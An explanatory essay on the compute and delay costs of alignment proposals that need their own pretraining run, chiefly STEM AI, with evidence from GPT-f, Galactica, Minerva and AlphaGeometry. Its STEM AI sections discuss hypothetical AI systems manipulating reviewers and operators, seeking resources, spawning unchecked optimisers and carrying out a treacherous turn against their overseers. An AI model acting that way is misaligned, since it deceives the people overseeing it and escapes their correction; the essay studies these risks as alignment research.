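# Alignment proposals that need their own pretraining run: what they cost and which cheaper variants exist

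## Base models, pretraining runs and what "competitive" means

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. Most alignment methods for language models take a finished general-purpose model and train it further. A smaller group of proposals cannot start from such a model because they concern what the model learns in the first place. STEM AI, for example, would teach a model science and engineering but keep it ignorant of people. A developer cannot easily remove knowledge of people from a general model later, so this kind of proposal needs its own run of pretraining, the longest and usually most expensive stage of training.

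### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It computes its predictions using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, the network predicts the next token, software compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights slightly to give the correct token a higher score. The model's knowledge comes from the training text, which is why some researchers want to change that text.

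Pretraining is the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token over a corpus of trillions of tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Midtraining, which some papers call annealing, follows with a shorter period of next-token training on selected data. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, found no standard definition of the term and defined it as an intermediate phase that mixes specialised material, such as code and mathematics, with general pretraining text. These two stages produce the base model, which continues text competently but is not yet an assistant.

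Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. The developer shows the model examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), trains it on comparisons between better and worse answers (preference training), and rewards it for answers that turn out well (reinforcement learning).

Developers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the standard estimate of training compute:

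C ≈ 6NT

Here N is the number of active parameters and T the number of tokens processed. The factor of 6 comes from adding the roughly 2 FLOP per parameter needed to run one token through the network, a multiplication and an addition, to the roughly 4 needed to compute the corrections to the weights. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token because the model must first generate the text it learns from. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts 8 FLOP per parameter for each generated token, 2 for generating it and 6 for training on it.

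The formula is easy to apply to Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints of every stage. The larger model has 32 billion parameters and was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which works out at about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A midtraining run of 100 billion tokens comes to about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, less than 2 per cent as much.

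Midtraining often takes about a tenth of all tokens, but the share varies widely. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives token counts for two open models. The smaller Olmo 3, with 7 billion parameters, used 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining, 150 billion for midtraining (including training on long documents) and 45 billion for post-training. The other model used 8 trillion, 3.2 trillion and 37.5 billion for the same stages. Midtraining therefore made up about 2.5 per cent of the base model's tokens for Olmo 3 and nearly 29 per cent for the other model.

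Post-training makes up a larger share of training when measured in time than in tokens. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 47 days for the base model and about 9 for post-training. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on another open model, puts post-training at 0.6 per cent of the FLOP but 1.7 per cent of the GPU-hours (roughly 4,000, against 235,000 for pretraining), because post-training ran the chips at well under a tenth of their peak speed. The share can also grow after release. The Olmo team later continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which used a little over a tenth as many GPU-days as pretraining. If a developer spends heavily on post-training, a separate base is a smaller expense by comparison, but that base then needs the heavy post-training too.

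### Why one base serves many products

The Olmo 3 team used Olmo 3 Base to make a model that reasons at length before it answers, another that answers directly, and a set of research models with reinforcement learning applied straight to the base. None of them needed its own pretraining run. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford survey, had already noted that developers can spread the cost of training such models over many applications, which makes them economically attractive. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) describes pretraining as a large fixed cost and each fine-tuned version as a much smaller added cost, so the average cost falls as output grows.

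An alignment proposal that needs its own pretraining run can't share the cost of a base model with other products. As an invented example, if a base model costs 100 units and serves five products, each product's share is 20 units. A sixth product that needs its own pretraining run bears the full 100. If post-training adds 5 units per product, the total is 25 units for each product that shares the base model and 105 for the one that doesn't.

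Even that comparison understates the extra cost of a product with its own pretraining run. Once the shared base exists, the developer has already spent the 100 units, so another ordinary product adds only the 5 units of post-training, while a product with its own run still adds 105. Researchers who compare post-training methods also leave out shared pretraining. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, for example, subtracts 6N times the number of pretraining tokens from every total because every run shares that compute. A proposal that needs its own pretraining run doesn't share it, so subtracting it would leave out most of the proposal's cost.

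### Aligned and competitive

The vocabulary for judging such proposals comes largely from *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), which compares the 11 proposals on four criteria, two about safety and two about cost and usefulness.

Outer alignment is the question of whether we would like a model that was trying to optimise the given loss or reward. Inner alignment is the question of how training can guarantee that the model it produces is trying to do that. For example, a developer might reward a model whenever human raters approve of its answers. Outer alignment fails if a model seeking approval would flatter and mislead the raters, and inner alignment fails if the model ends up seeking something else that happened to earn approval during training.

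A proposal is training competitive if a team, or a group of teams, with a reasonable lead could carry out the training procedure "without completely throwing away that lead". It is performance competitive if the finished product would satisfy the use cases for advanced AI and fill the economic niches that people want it to fill.

Hubinger wants a proposal to be both safe and competitive because either is easy to achieve alone. Doing nothing is safe in the sense that it cannot directly cause a catastrophe, but other people would still build unsafe systems. A proposal has to reduce the overall danger. Hubinger says it can do this by showing how to build safe advanced AI, by producing a system strong enough to help with further alignment research, or by giving its owner a decisive strategic advantage to use against the remaining risk. A safe model that is too weak or too late for any of these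 leaves the overall danger unchanged, as doing nothing would.

Training competitiveness has no fixed threshold. A team with a year's lead can accept a run that delays it by three months, but a team with a ten-week lead would fall behind. The definition also combines money and time in one criterion, which is awkward for proposals that repeat a long stage of training. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020), published two months before Hubinger's paper, separates them into cost-competitiveness and date-competitiveness, alongside performance. In its example, if the first very capable system quickly takes off and decides everything, a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price but arrives 100 days later loses. If AI takes over the economy gradually across decades, the same 100 days hardly matter.

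### What goes into the bill

An account of what it takes to carry out a proposal needs to include the compute for the run, data preparation, repeated post-training, the compute needed to regain lost capability, and the delay.

The compute of the run is 6NT, where T covers only the tokens the developer would not otherwise have processed. Data preparation means finding, filtering, labelling or rewriting the text, and the compute it takes varies widely with the tool. Olmo's pretraining mix came from a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens. Passing that pool once through a classifier with 100 million parameters would take about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, under 0.2 per cent of the compute used to pretrain the larger Olmo model. Having a 7-billion-parameter model read the whole pool would take about 12 per cent.

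Post-training has to be repeated for a new base model because it needs its own settings. Ettinger and colleagues say that the theory is not developed enough to predict these settings, so they ran several experiments to find the best ones for a given base model. For supervised fine-tuning alone, they tested four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Less of the human work has to be repeated. According to the blog post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, OpenAI's pipeline from a pretrained model to an aligned one took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, because the team could reuse data and code.

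The same post proposes measuring lost capability by the extra compute needed to make up for it. If the aligned model needs T per cent more compute at inference (when people use it) to match the unaligned model's score, the tax is T per cent. If it has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100 per cent. The total extra compute grows with use. If a developer spends ten times the training compute on serving a model over its life, a 10 per cent tax uses as much compute as training it again. How much tax is acceptable depends on the buyer. According to the post, even 10 per cent might be prohibitive in a competitive market, while a tax of ten or even a hundred times could be acceptable for a system that does alignment research. If that research would otherwise take 1 per cent of the cost of developing a new model, a 1,000 per cent tax raises that to 11 per cent,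 which a developer might well accept.

This measure is limited for proposals that remove knowledge, because extra attempts help a model that sometimes gets the answer but do little for one that never learned the subject. In that case, the lost performance is either intended or a flaw that no practical amount of inference will fix.

Delay is the calendar time that the proposal adds. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* measures it from the point when the pretrained model is ready, which suits methods that start from that model. If a proposal needs a separate base, the delay also includes pretraining. On Olmo's figures, that means 56 days instead of the 9 needed with an existing base. A developer with a spare cluster can avoid most of the wait by training the second base alongside the first, but has to pay for the extra hardware.

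### Changed run, second run, late branch

Two people can put the cost of one proposal 100 units apart and both be right, because they have different situations in mind.

In a changed run, the developer was going to train its next base model anyway, and the proposal alters only what goes into it. This adds almost no compute, because the developer would have spent the 100 units and post-trained the new base regardless. The large burdens are data preparation, which has to cover the whole corpus, and lost capability, which affects all five products. If the altered base needs 10 per cent more inference compute, so does every product built on it. A team that discovers a fault in its filter after the run must either keep the flawed base until the next generation or train again.

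The sixth product requires a second run. The developer keeps its general base for ordinary customers and trains another for the special purpose, so the total goes from 100 units to 200. The compute, repeated post-training and delay are all large, and data preparation takes at least as much work as before. Lost capability does less damage, though, because it affects only the product that needs the safety property. A base with no knowledge of people would make a poor chatbot but might still be worth having in a chemistry laboratory.

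In a late branch, the developer takes a checkpoint from near the end of an existing run and trains the last stretch twice, once with the usual data and once with the altered data. If that stretch is a tenth of a 100-unit run, the total is 90 shared units plus two endings of 10, or 110. The final training stage in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, could serve as such a branch. It used about 50 billion tokens, half of them general web text that the model had not yet seen. A late branch needs little data preparation because it uses little data. On Olmo's figures, midtraining and the long-document stage together took about two and a half days, so the nine days of post-training would take up the most time.

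A late branch may not work. Liu and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens, and varied when code entered the mix and in what proportion. High proportions worked well when code was introduced early, but later introduction called for lower ones, and the team concluded that adding more code could not make up for the late start. These models are small, and the experiment tests whether training can add a skill late, not whether it can instil a preference. Keeping a model ignorant of unwanted subjects is harder still, because by the time of the branch it has already read nine-tenths of the corpus, including those subjects.

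The cheapest of the three situations may therefore be unavailable to the proposals that most need a change in pretraining. Assessing each proposal means working out which safety property actually needs a new run and what that run costs.

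## 2019–2020: Training only on science to avoid modelling humans

A model trained on most of the internet learns a great deal about people before anyone trains it to be an assistant. In early 2019, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* that such knowledge could itself be a hazard. They had no particular system in mind, but in 2020 Hubinger described one called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

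### Why a model of people might be dangerous

Kumar and Garrabrant use "human model" to mean whatever a system learns in order to predict or imitate what people want, approve of, think or do. Most alignment methods of the time relied on one. Human values are hard to write down, so researchers planned to have the system learn them from stated preferences, behaviour or approval. But approval is only a proxy for people's actual preferences, because it reflects what looks good to them given limited time and information rather than what they would want on reflection.

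The post's main example is an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. The developers test it on invented city data, and it returns sensible-looking designs with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust those designs more if the system knew nothing about people. A system that knows what reviewers like could make a bad design look good to them, which it could hardly do if it knew only about transport.

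Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of a system's designs are good, and that reviewers pass 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. A design that passes then has a 66 per cent chance of being good. If the system can tailor its designs to please reviewers, and 80 per cent of the bad ones pass too, that chance drops to 33 per cent. Passing review is then little evidence that a design is good, since 30 per cent were good to begin with.

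Leaving out human models reduces this problem but does not remove it. When reviewers reject a bad design, the developers revise it and try again, and over many rounds this favours systems whose faults the reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is much weaker, because it acts only between versions of the system and not inside the system's own search for a good answer.

They also worry about programming errors. A team may build something slightly different from what it designed, so similar designs should be safe too. If a bug reverses the sign of the objective, a system that cares about solving puzzles is less frightening than one that cares about human preferences. OpenAI made this kind of error when it fine-tuned GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on human ratings. A code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the term that kept the text fluent. OpenAI had told raters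 to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, though its English stayed natural.

A system that manipulates its operators is another nearby design. With a good psychological model of them, it can work out which mistakes they are likely to make and which loopholes they will overlook. The post also argues that if a system cares about human values, outsiders can control it by threatening those values. This argument seems weaker to me than the others, because such threats only work on a system that is already largely aligned.

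The last two risks in the post come from modelling people in detail. An accurate enough simulation of a person could share whatever makes people matter morally, so a system could mistreat it, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mind crime. And because people pursue goals, a system that models them might develop goal-directed parts of its own, although Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds only a little risk. The points about audits and manipulation matter most for designing a pretraining run, because both depend on what the system knows.

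### What goes missing without human models

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that a system that knows nothing about people cannot guess what its users mean. Someone therefore has to specify each useful task without referring to humans, and explicit specifications usually leave out something people care about. Some human ways of thinking may also be worth copying for performance alone, and copying them could bring in information about human preferences. Even if the approach fully succeeded and produced a system that could prove any theorem or manufacture anything atom by atom, its owners would still have to work out how to use it to bring about a good future.

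They conclude that developers should model humans very well or not at all, and should decide which early on. They note that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world (one that software builds by rule) would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. This is the closest they come to proposing a training method, and they don't discuss what one would cost.

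*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a conversation in which Rohin Shah of DeepMind pressed Garrabrant on the idea. By then Garrabrant had a reason for it that he thought was better than any in the post. He thought overseers might be able to tell a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people, but he saw no hope of telling a system that models people for legitimate reasons from one that models them in order to manipulate them. A ban on all thought about humans would therefore be much easier to enforce than a ban on manipulative thought alone.

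Shah agreed that modelling people is close to manipulating them, but he doubted that avoiding human models was the right remedy. His main objection was that it rules out human oversight of how a system reasons, because a system that learns from such oversight also learns about its overseers. He thought oversight could reduce the danger more than keeping the system ignorant of people would. He also argued that human modelling is a matter of degree and depends mostly on the task. Sales requires a lot of it, while physics requires very little even when people provide the feedback.

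That last argument depends on whether training starts from random weights. A physics system trained from scratch may learn little about people from feedback on its physics. But if it starts as a general language model, it has already learned about people, and choosing physics as its task can't prevent that.

### STEM AI on the four criteria

STEM AI requires training a model from scratch. Hubinger describes training it purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, while developers use transparency tools (methods for inspecting what a network computes) to make sure it models nothing outside these subjects. The hope is that a model without a complex picture of human behaviour would be much less able to trick people.

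He concludes that the proposal is not outer aligned, because he expects the best possible STEM AI, in the limit of training, to have instrumental goals that put it at odds with humans. The usual example is acquiring resources, which helps with almost any objective. He doesn't think this rules the proposal out, since it could still be safe overall if training never produces that kind of optimiser in practice.

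The proposal therefore depends mostly on inner alignment, and here Hubinger identifies a gap in the sandboxing. A model that reasons only about the problems it is given could still create other models that reason about more. For example, it might answer a hard chemistry question by writing a learning program and running it on laboratory data. The first model would pass inspection because it has reasoned only about chemistry, but the program is not restricted in this way and may learn from the data that technicians intervene at certain times and stop the experiment after some results.

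He sees two ways to fix this problem. Developers could try to prevent the model from running any optimisation of its own, or they could make sure that any such optimisation is myopic, meaning that it picks outputs by a fixed standard and ignores their later consequences. Keeping the model ignorant of people might make either condition easier to enforce, because a model that represents agents is more likely to become one. But both conditions require tools that can recognise optimisation inside a network, so a separate pretraining run doesn't remove the need for interpretability research.

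In the conversation with Garrabrant, Shah raised a related worry about much more capable systems. He mostly accepted that a somewhat superhuman STEM system could not carry out a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it can safely act against its operators, because this requires a model of the operators. But he thought a far more capable system with its own goals would seek resources, study the outside world to get them, and could learn about people very quickly. At that level of capability, he found STEM AI much scarier than the alternatives. Garrabrant replied that he did not want anyone to rely on STEM AI forever.

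Hubinger considers performance competitiveness one of the biggest sticking points, because a system confined to STEM problems can't do most of what people want from advanced AI. But he argues that the remaining uses may be enough. Applied to protein folding or nanotechnology, STEM AI could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, and could help cure major illnesses. If those gains are the reason for building advanced AI, STEM AI might be an acceptable substitute. It could also give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and so the means to invest heavily in aligning more general systems.

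Hubinger says STEM AI is the only one of the 11 proposals that cannot do alignment work, because its safety depends on not thinking about humans, which rules out thinking about how to align AI with them. This is a problem if people want the first advanced AI to help align the second. Technology from a STEM AI might then make advanced AI easier to build without making it any more likely to be safe. He suggests steering the system towards science that could help indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation, but says it is quite unclear whether this is possible or would help.

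A participant in the discussion that Bensinger transcribed suggested letting the model work on the abstract mathematics of agents and decisions, which need not mention humans. Garrabrant said that reasoning about agents in general was already scary, though less so than reasoning about people. Shah would have ruled it out, which would also exclude a good part of alignment theory. Garrabrant gave what he called a silly example of an indirect route: using the system's science to turn Jupiter into a supercomputer and run an enormous simulated hierarchy of human advisers on it. He also mentioned brain scanning, a less exotic option. Shah would have bet against any such plan, though perhaps not with 99 per cent confidence.

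### Training competitiveness and the missing base model

Hubinger discusses training competitiveness in one short paragraph. He says it will probably depend on how hard STEM problems are for the best machine-learning methods compared with problems in other domains, such as language or robotics. He points to progress in theorem proving and protein folding, but leaves open how well these techniques will scale to difficult problems.

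This compares how well machines learn different subjects, which is only part of what his definition requires. Even if science is easier to learn than language, a team could still lose its lead, because the STEM model needs a pretraining run that a rival's science product may not. Suppose that, in the earlier invented example, a STEM base takes only 40 units instead of 100 because science is easier to learn. With 5 units of post-training, the STEM developer needs 45 units in total, while a rival who already owns a general base needs only the 5 for post-training.

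If a general base doesn't help with the scientific task, the rival has to train a specialised model too, and STEM AI's only added disadvantages are the transparency checks and the loss of any useful data the developer leaves out. The comparison therefore depends on how much a general base helps, which varies by scientific task and which Hubinger's paragraph doesn't estimate.

The omission is easier to understand because training a scientific model from scratch was not unusual in 2020, and Hubinger's example of a successful predictive model was GPT-2. Garrabrant left out the same cost. He said in the 2021 conversation that he was largely not thinking about capability, only about risk.

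Shah said that without human examples, a developer has to find general reasoning through something like evolution. Learning it from humans seemed so much easier to him that it would probably be the best approach in most cases. Each piece of good decision-making that people supply speeds up the search. Garrabrant answered that designers can take hints from how ideal reasoning ought to work without putting humans into the system. He conceded that a long search could produce reasoning so alien that nobody understands it, which makes the search a safety risk as well as an expense. Taking the whole plan's practicality into account, Shah thought that iterated distillation and amplification, which trains AI systems to learn from human experts with AI helpers, was more than 100 times as likely to work.

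A commenter on the blog version of Hubinger's paper partly defended expensive training on the grounds that it is a one-time cost, while poor performance is a drawback every time people use the model. That is a fair point for a scientific model that stays in use for a long time. But frontier developers replace their base models regularly, so a developer training only on STEM data would have to pay for a new run with each generation or fall behind.

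### Microscope AI and existing predictors

In Microscope AI, the proposal just before STEM AI in Hubinger's list, developers train a model to predict a body of data and use transparency tools to verify that it performs no optimisation. They then study the model's internals to find out what it has learned about the data, and people use that knowledge to make their own decisions. The proposal's safety depends on this verification and on the model never acting in the world.

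Hubinger asks whether training a predictor is a competitive way to get useful information out of data. Given the success of models such as GPT-2, he thinks powerful predictors will probably be competitive to train, but he is less sure about the cost of extracting what they know. The proposal doesn't require the predictor to be ignorant of people. A developer could use an existing base model if it covers the right data and passes the check for optimisation, and would need a second pretraining run only if it doesn't. Extraction would then be the main expense, and the same tools could be used on many models.

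This limits Microscope AI's performance. Better human understanding might be enough for a few large decisions, such as those of a chief executive, but it doesn't help with the many small ones where hiring a person would cost too much. One reader who graded the 11 proposals in the blog post's comments rated Microscope AI high for trustworthiness and very low for power, and STEM AI slightly closer to the middle on both. These are one person's impressions, but they are consistent with a tradeoff between trustworthiness and performance. STEM AI is more useful because it gives answers directly, but it needs a special base model because people have to trust those answers.

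### Human traces in scientific text

STEM AI assumes that a model can learn science without learning about scientists. Kumar and Garrabrant had already doubted that any task is fully independent of people. A transit system exists for human passengers, so its specification has to include information about them, and even abstract puzzles contain information about their designers.

Scientific writing contains a lot of information about how people think. Researchers write papers to persuade, so they explain in the introduction why the reader should care and answer likely objections from reviewers in the discussion. Textbook writers order their material so that students can follow it, and their warnings about common mistakes amount to a rough model of how human learners go wrong. Engineering documents describe how operators misread dials. A model has to learn some of this to predict such text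 well.

A developer could begin by removing subjects that are openly about people, such as psychology, economics and political science. The remaining papers and textbooks would still contain writing meant to persuade and teach. Removing medicine too would exclude more material about people, but it would also weaken the case for the proposal, since curing illness is one of the benefits Hubinger cites. Molecular biology could perhaps stay, but clinical trials are harder to keep because they involve patients who report their own symptoms, miss doses and respond to placebos.

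The strictest option is to exclude human prose and keep formal proofs, protein sequences, measurements and simulations. Hubinger's wording, which has the model train on "abstract" problems, fits this option best. When a listener asked how anyone would build such a system, Garrabrant said that people can already make a Go program that does not model humans, and that something close to self-play might work for parts of mathematics or physics, where a computer can check the answers. He could not say how to get from there to reliable brain-scanning technology, and called the problem "super hard". Without language, the operators also have to pose every question in formal terms, which brings back the specification problem.

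Developers would not have to remove every trace of humans from the training data, since the aim is to prevent manipulation. A model that has learned only that mathematicians like short lemmas does not know enough about people to deceive its operators. Developers would need a measure of how much human information is too much, and Garrabrant said that the right concept did not yet exist. He had mentioned mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, but he did not intend it as the actual test. A strong enough reasoner could also combine weak traces into a better picture of people than any single document contains.

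Another commenter on Hubinger's post conjectured that useful science requires a human perspective, so a STEM AI cannot be good at science without modelling humans. This is too strong as a general rule, since Shah cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, as superhuman scientific work without human models. But Shah also expected that training a system to reason well across STEM in general, without learning from humans, would probably fail, and general reasoning is where scientific prose would help most. A developer who keeps the prose in the training data therefore pays for a separate base model that is only partly ignorant of people. Removing the prose gives a cleaner safety property, but the developer may have to settle for a set of narrow tools.

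## From 2020 on: Scientific models built from scratch and from a general base

Hubinger's 2020 case for STEM AI left open how much a scientific model gains from starting from a general base. Several groups have since built mathematical and scientific models both from scratch and from a general base, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety, and their results allow a rough estimate of that gain.

### What general pretraining is worth in data

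Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the gain in units of training data. They trained language models of many sizes on Python code, some from random weights and some after pretraining on ordinary text. When Python was scarce, the pretrained models reached a lower loss (a measure of prediction error) from the same amount of it. The team then worked out how much extra Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to reach that loss, and called this amount the effective data transferred. A simple formula fits the results:

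D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the Python used for fine-tuning, both in characters. N is the number of parameters, excluding token and position embeddings. For transfer from text to Python, the fitted constants are k = 1.9 × 10⁴, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. The formula applies only when the target data is scarce, which the team defined as at most a tenth of what a model of that size needs to get within about 1 per cent of its best possible performance.

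For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, N^β is about 774 and D_F^α about 9.7, so D_T is roughly 142 million characters. The formula therefore implies that pretraining on text was worth about 475 times as much Python as the model had. The paper's estimate from its measurements for this case is about 1,000 times, so the formula is only a rough guide to any single model.

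The same formula gives a multiplier of about 72 instead of 475 when there is ten times as much Python. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold raises the multiplier by a factor of 2.4. Starting from scratch is therefore the biggest disadvantage for a large model in a field with little data, which is inconvenient for anyone who wants a powerful science-only system.

The multiplier also depends on the pretraining text. When half of that text was code in other programming languages, k rose to 2.1 × 10⁵ and α fell to 0.096, which gives a multiplier of about 1,800 in the same example. A science-only developer could still pretrain on a neighbouring field, such as chemistry before materials science.

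Web text contains some Python, so the apparent transfer might have come from stray code. To check, Hernandez and colleagues added Python equal to 0.3 per cent of the text. If stray code had explained the whole effect, this would have doubled the effective data. The effective data instead grew by a factor of 4.5, so most of the effect was real transfer.

The advantage shrank as Python became plentiful, and in the smallest models it reversed. Models with 1 million parameters did better when trained from scratch once they had more than 100 million characters of Python. The small pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the data that a model of their size could use. The team called this ossification, meaning that pretraining had left the weights hard to adapt. They did not try tuning the training settings to fix this, and said that large models might behave differently.

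These comparisons leave out the compute spent on pretraining, which flatters pretraining for a developer who has no general base yet.

The experiments also kept the amount of pretraining text fixed. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a formula that lets it vary:

L(p, f) = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

L is the loss, p the amount of pretraining, f the amount of fine-tuning data and E the error that no training can remove. The exponents are constants unrelated to those above. As p grows, the term with A shrinks towards zero, but G remains. The study calls G the transfer gap. If it is large, no amount of general text can replace data from the target field. The gap is probably small between web text and a physics textbook and much larger between web text and raw protein sequences, so the value of a general base should vary considerably across the sciences.

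### GPT-f: proving theorems with and without web text

In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) ran an early test of this kind at OpenAI. Their system, GPT-f, wrote proofs in Metamath, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Given a statement to prove, the model suggested 32 steps. A verifier discarded the invalid ones, and the search continued from the remaining subgoals, starting with those the model had reached most confidently.

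The training data came from a library of about 38,000 proofs, plus about 1 per cent more generated by software. Polu and Sutskever trained some models on this data alone and pretrained others first. The table gives the percentage of held-out theorems that each model proved.

| Training before the formal proofs | 160 million parameters | 700 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.96 | 31.58 |
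| Web text | 32.34 | 39.61 |
| Web text, then code | 33.61 | 41.55 |
| Web text, then mathematics and code | 34.79 | 42.56 |

Pretraining on web text alone added 3.4 percentage points for the smaller model and 8 for the larger. This agrees with the transfer formula, in which larger models gain more from pretraining. Without pretraining, more than quadrupling the model's size added only 2.6 points, so the smaller model with web pretraining did better than the larger model without it.

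The comparison does not hold compute equal. The pretrained models trained on 260 billion tokens of web text before any formal proofs, while the from-scratch models trained on about 18 billion tokens in total. But more passes over the same proofs would probably not have closed the gap, because those 18 billion tokens already amounted to about 18 passes, and Polu and Sutskever stopped training when the loss on held-out proofs was at its lowest.

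The table shows what a prover loses without any pretraining, which is more than it would lose if its pretraining only left out text about people. A developer of STEM AI would want to know the smaller loss, but every pretrained GPT-f model began with web text, and none began with only mathematics and code. Technical text might provide much of the benefit of pretraining, since an extra 16 billion tokens of mathematics and code added 2 to 3 points, after 260 billion tokens of web text had added 3 to 8. The results don't show whether technical text would help as much without the web text before it.

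### Galactica and Minerva

Two projects in 2022 came closer to the choice a science-only developer faces. For *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) at Meta trained a family of models from scratch on 106 billion tokens of mostly scientific material. Papers made up 83 per cent, and the rest was largely code, reference works and scientific databases, including protein sequences and chemical formulae. They trained the largest model, which had 120 billion parameters, on a little over four passes through the corpus.

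*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues at Google, 2022) introduced Minerva, a version of the general language model PaLM trained further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers, with 5 per cent general text mixed in. Both teams tested their models on MATH, a set of school and competition problems. The compute column below gives the 6NT estimate for the technical training only.

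| Model | Starting point | Technical training, tokens | Compute, FLOP | MATH score, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | Scratch | No separate stage | None | 8.8 |
| Galactica, 120 billion | Scratch | 450 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 20.4 |
| Minerva, 8 billion | PaLM | 164 billion | 8.5 × 10²¹ | 14.1 |
| Minerva, 62 billion | PaLM | 109 billion | 4.1 × 10²² | 27.6 |
| Minerva, 540 billion | PaLM | 26 billion | 8.4 × 10²² | 33.6 |

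These scores are out of date, but the gaps between them are still informative. The middle-sized Minerva had about half as many parameters as Galactica and needed about an eighth of the compute for its technical training, yet it scored 7 points higher. For a company that already had PaLM, building on it was clearly better than training from scratch. A company without a general base would also have had to pretrain PaLM, which took several times as much compute as the technical stage and would have eliminated most of the saving.

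The gap in scores between Minerva and Galactica also reflects differences in their technical data, not only the effect of general text. Minerva's technical data was almost entirely mathematical, while Galactica's also covered proteins, molecules and galaxies. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that Google had tuned Minerva specifically for text with mathematical notation. However, Galactica's training data included worked solutions to school mathematics problems, which should have helped it on this test.

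Galactica did well against general models without such tuning. It beat the largest PaLM on MATH with less than a quarter of the parameters. When Taylor and colleagues asked models to write out named equations, Galactica got 68.2 per cent right and the best GPT-3 model of the time got 49 per cent. Galactica also tended to do better than Chinchilla, DeepMind's strong general model, on mathematical and graduate-level questions, though Chinchilla seemed stronger on high-school subjects and on questions that mainly call for memorised facts. Galactica's results are a fair argument for choosing scientific text if a developer can use only scientific or only general text. Google had the advantage of being able to use both for Minerva.

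A shortage of data also limited Galactica. The loss on held-out text fell through four passes over the corpus, but the largest model began to overfit at the start of the fifth, so the team stopped training. A larger science-only model would have needed more scientific text. The larger Olmo 3 model was pretrained on about 50 times as many tokens as Galactica's corpus contained, but a developer who wants to leave people out of the training data can't use most of that kind of material.

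Even so, Galactica would not have met STEM AI's safety condition. The papers in its corpus contained traces of people, and the corpus also included encyclopaedias, filtered web pages and examples of dialogue. During training, the models also improved on a set of 57 mostly non-scientific tasks, so although Meta had paid for a separate base, the model still learned a good deal outside science. This did not matter to Meta, which wanted a useful research tool, but a developer who wanted a model ignorant of people would have had to cut the corpus much further and would have run out of text sooner.

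### Geometry learned from synthetic proofs

A developer can avoid the shortage if software can generate the training data. Trinh, Wu and colleagues did this with AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system for plane geometry (*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, 2024). Its language model started from random weights and learned only from computer-generated proofs.

The software started with nearly a billion random sets of geometric premises. A symbolic engine, which applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra, deduced whatever followed from each set. The software then traced each conclusion back to the premises and steps it depended on, producing a theorem with its proof. Some proofs used auxiliary constructions, which are points that the theorem does not mention, such as the midpoint a student adds to the base of a triangle to prove something about its angles. The engine cannot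 invent such points, so the language model mainly needed to learn to add them. The process yielded 100 million distinct theorems with proofs, about 9 per cent of them with auxiliary constructions.

The engine first deduces everything it can. If that doesn't solve the problem, the language model proposes another point and the engine tries again. Trinh and colleagues tested this on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main world competition for school students. The engine alone solved 14. It solved 15 when GPT-4 proposed the extra points, 18 with rules of thumb written by people, and 25 with AlphaGeometry's own language model. With a fifth as much training data, the system still solved 21.

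GPT-4 had only written instructions and a few examples, so its result mostly shows the value of training on the right data. It doesn't show whether a general model with the same training would have done better. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*.

One comparison used two models with 3.3 billion parameters. One started from random weights, and the other was a version of Gemini, Google's general model family, already trained on public mathematics datasets. Both then trained on the same synthetic geometry data. The Gemini model had a lower loss at first, but the two losses had converged after 200 billion tokens. The models also solved the same number of problems from a set of 50 drawn from 25 years of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

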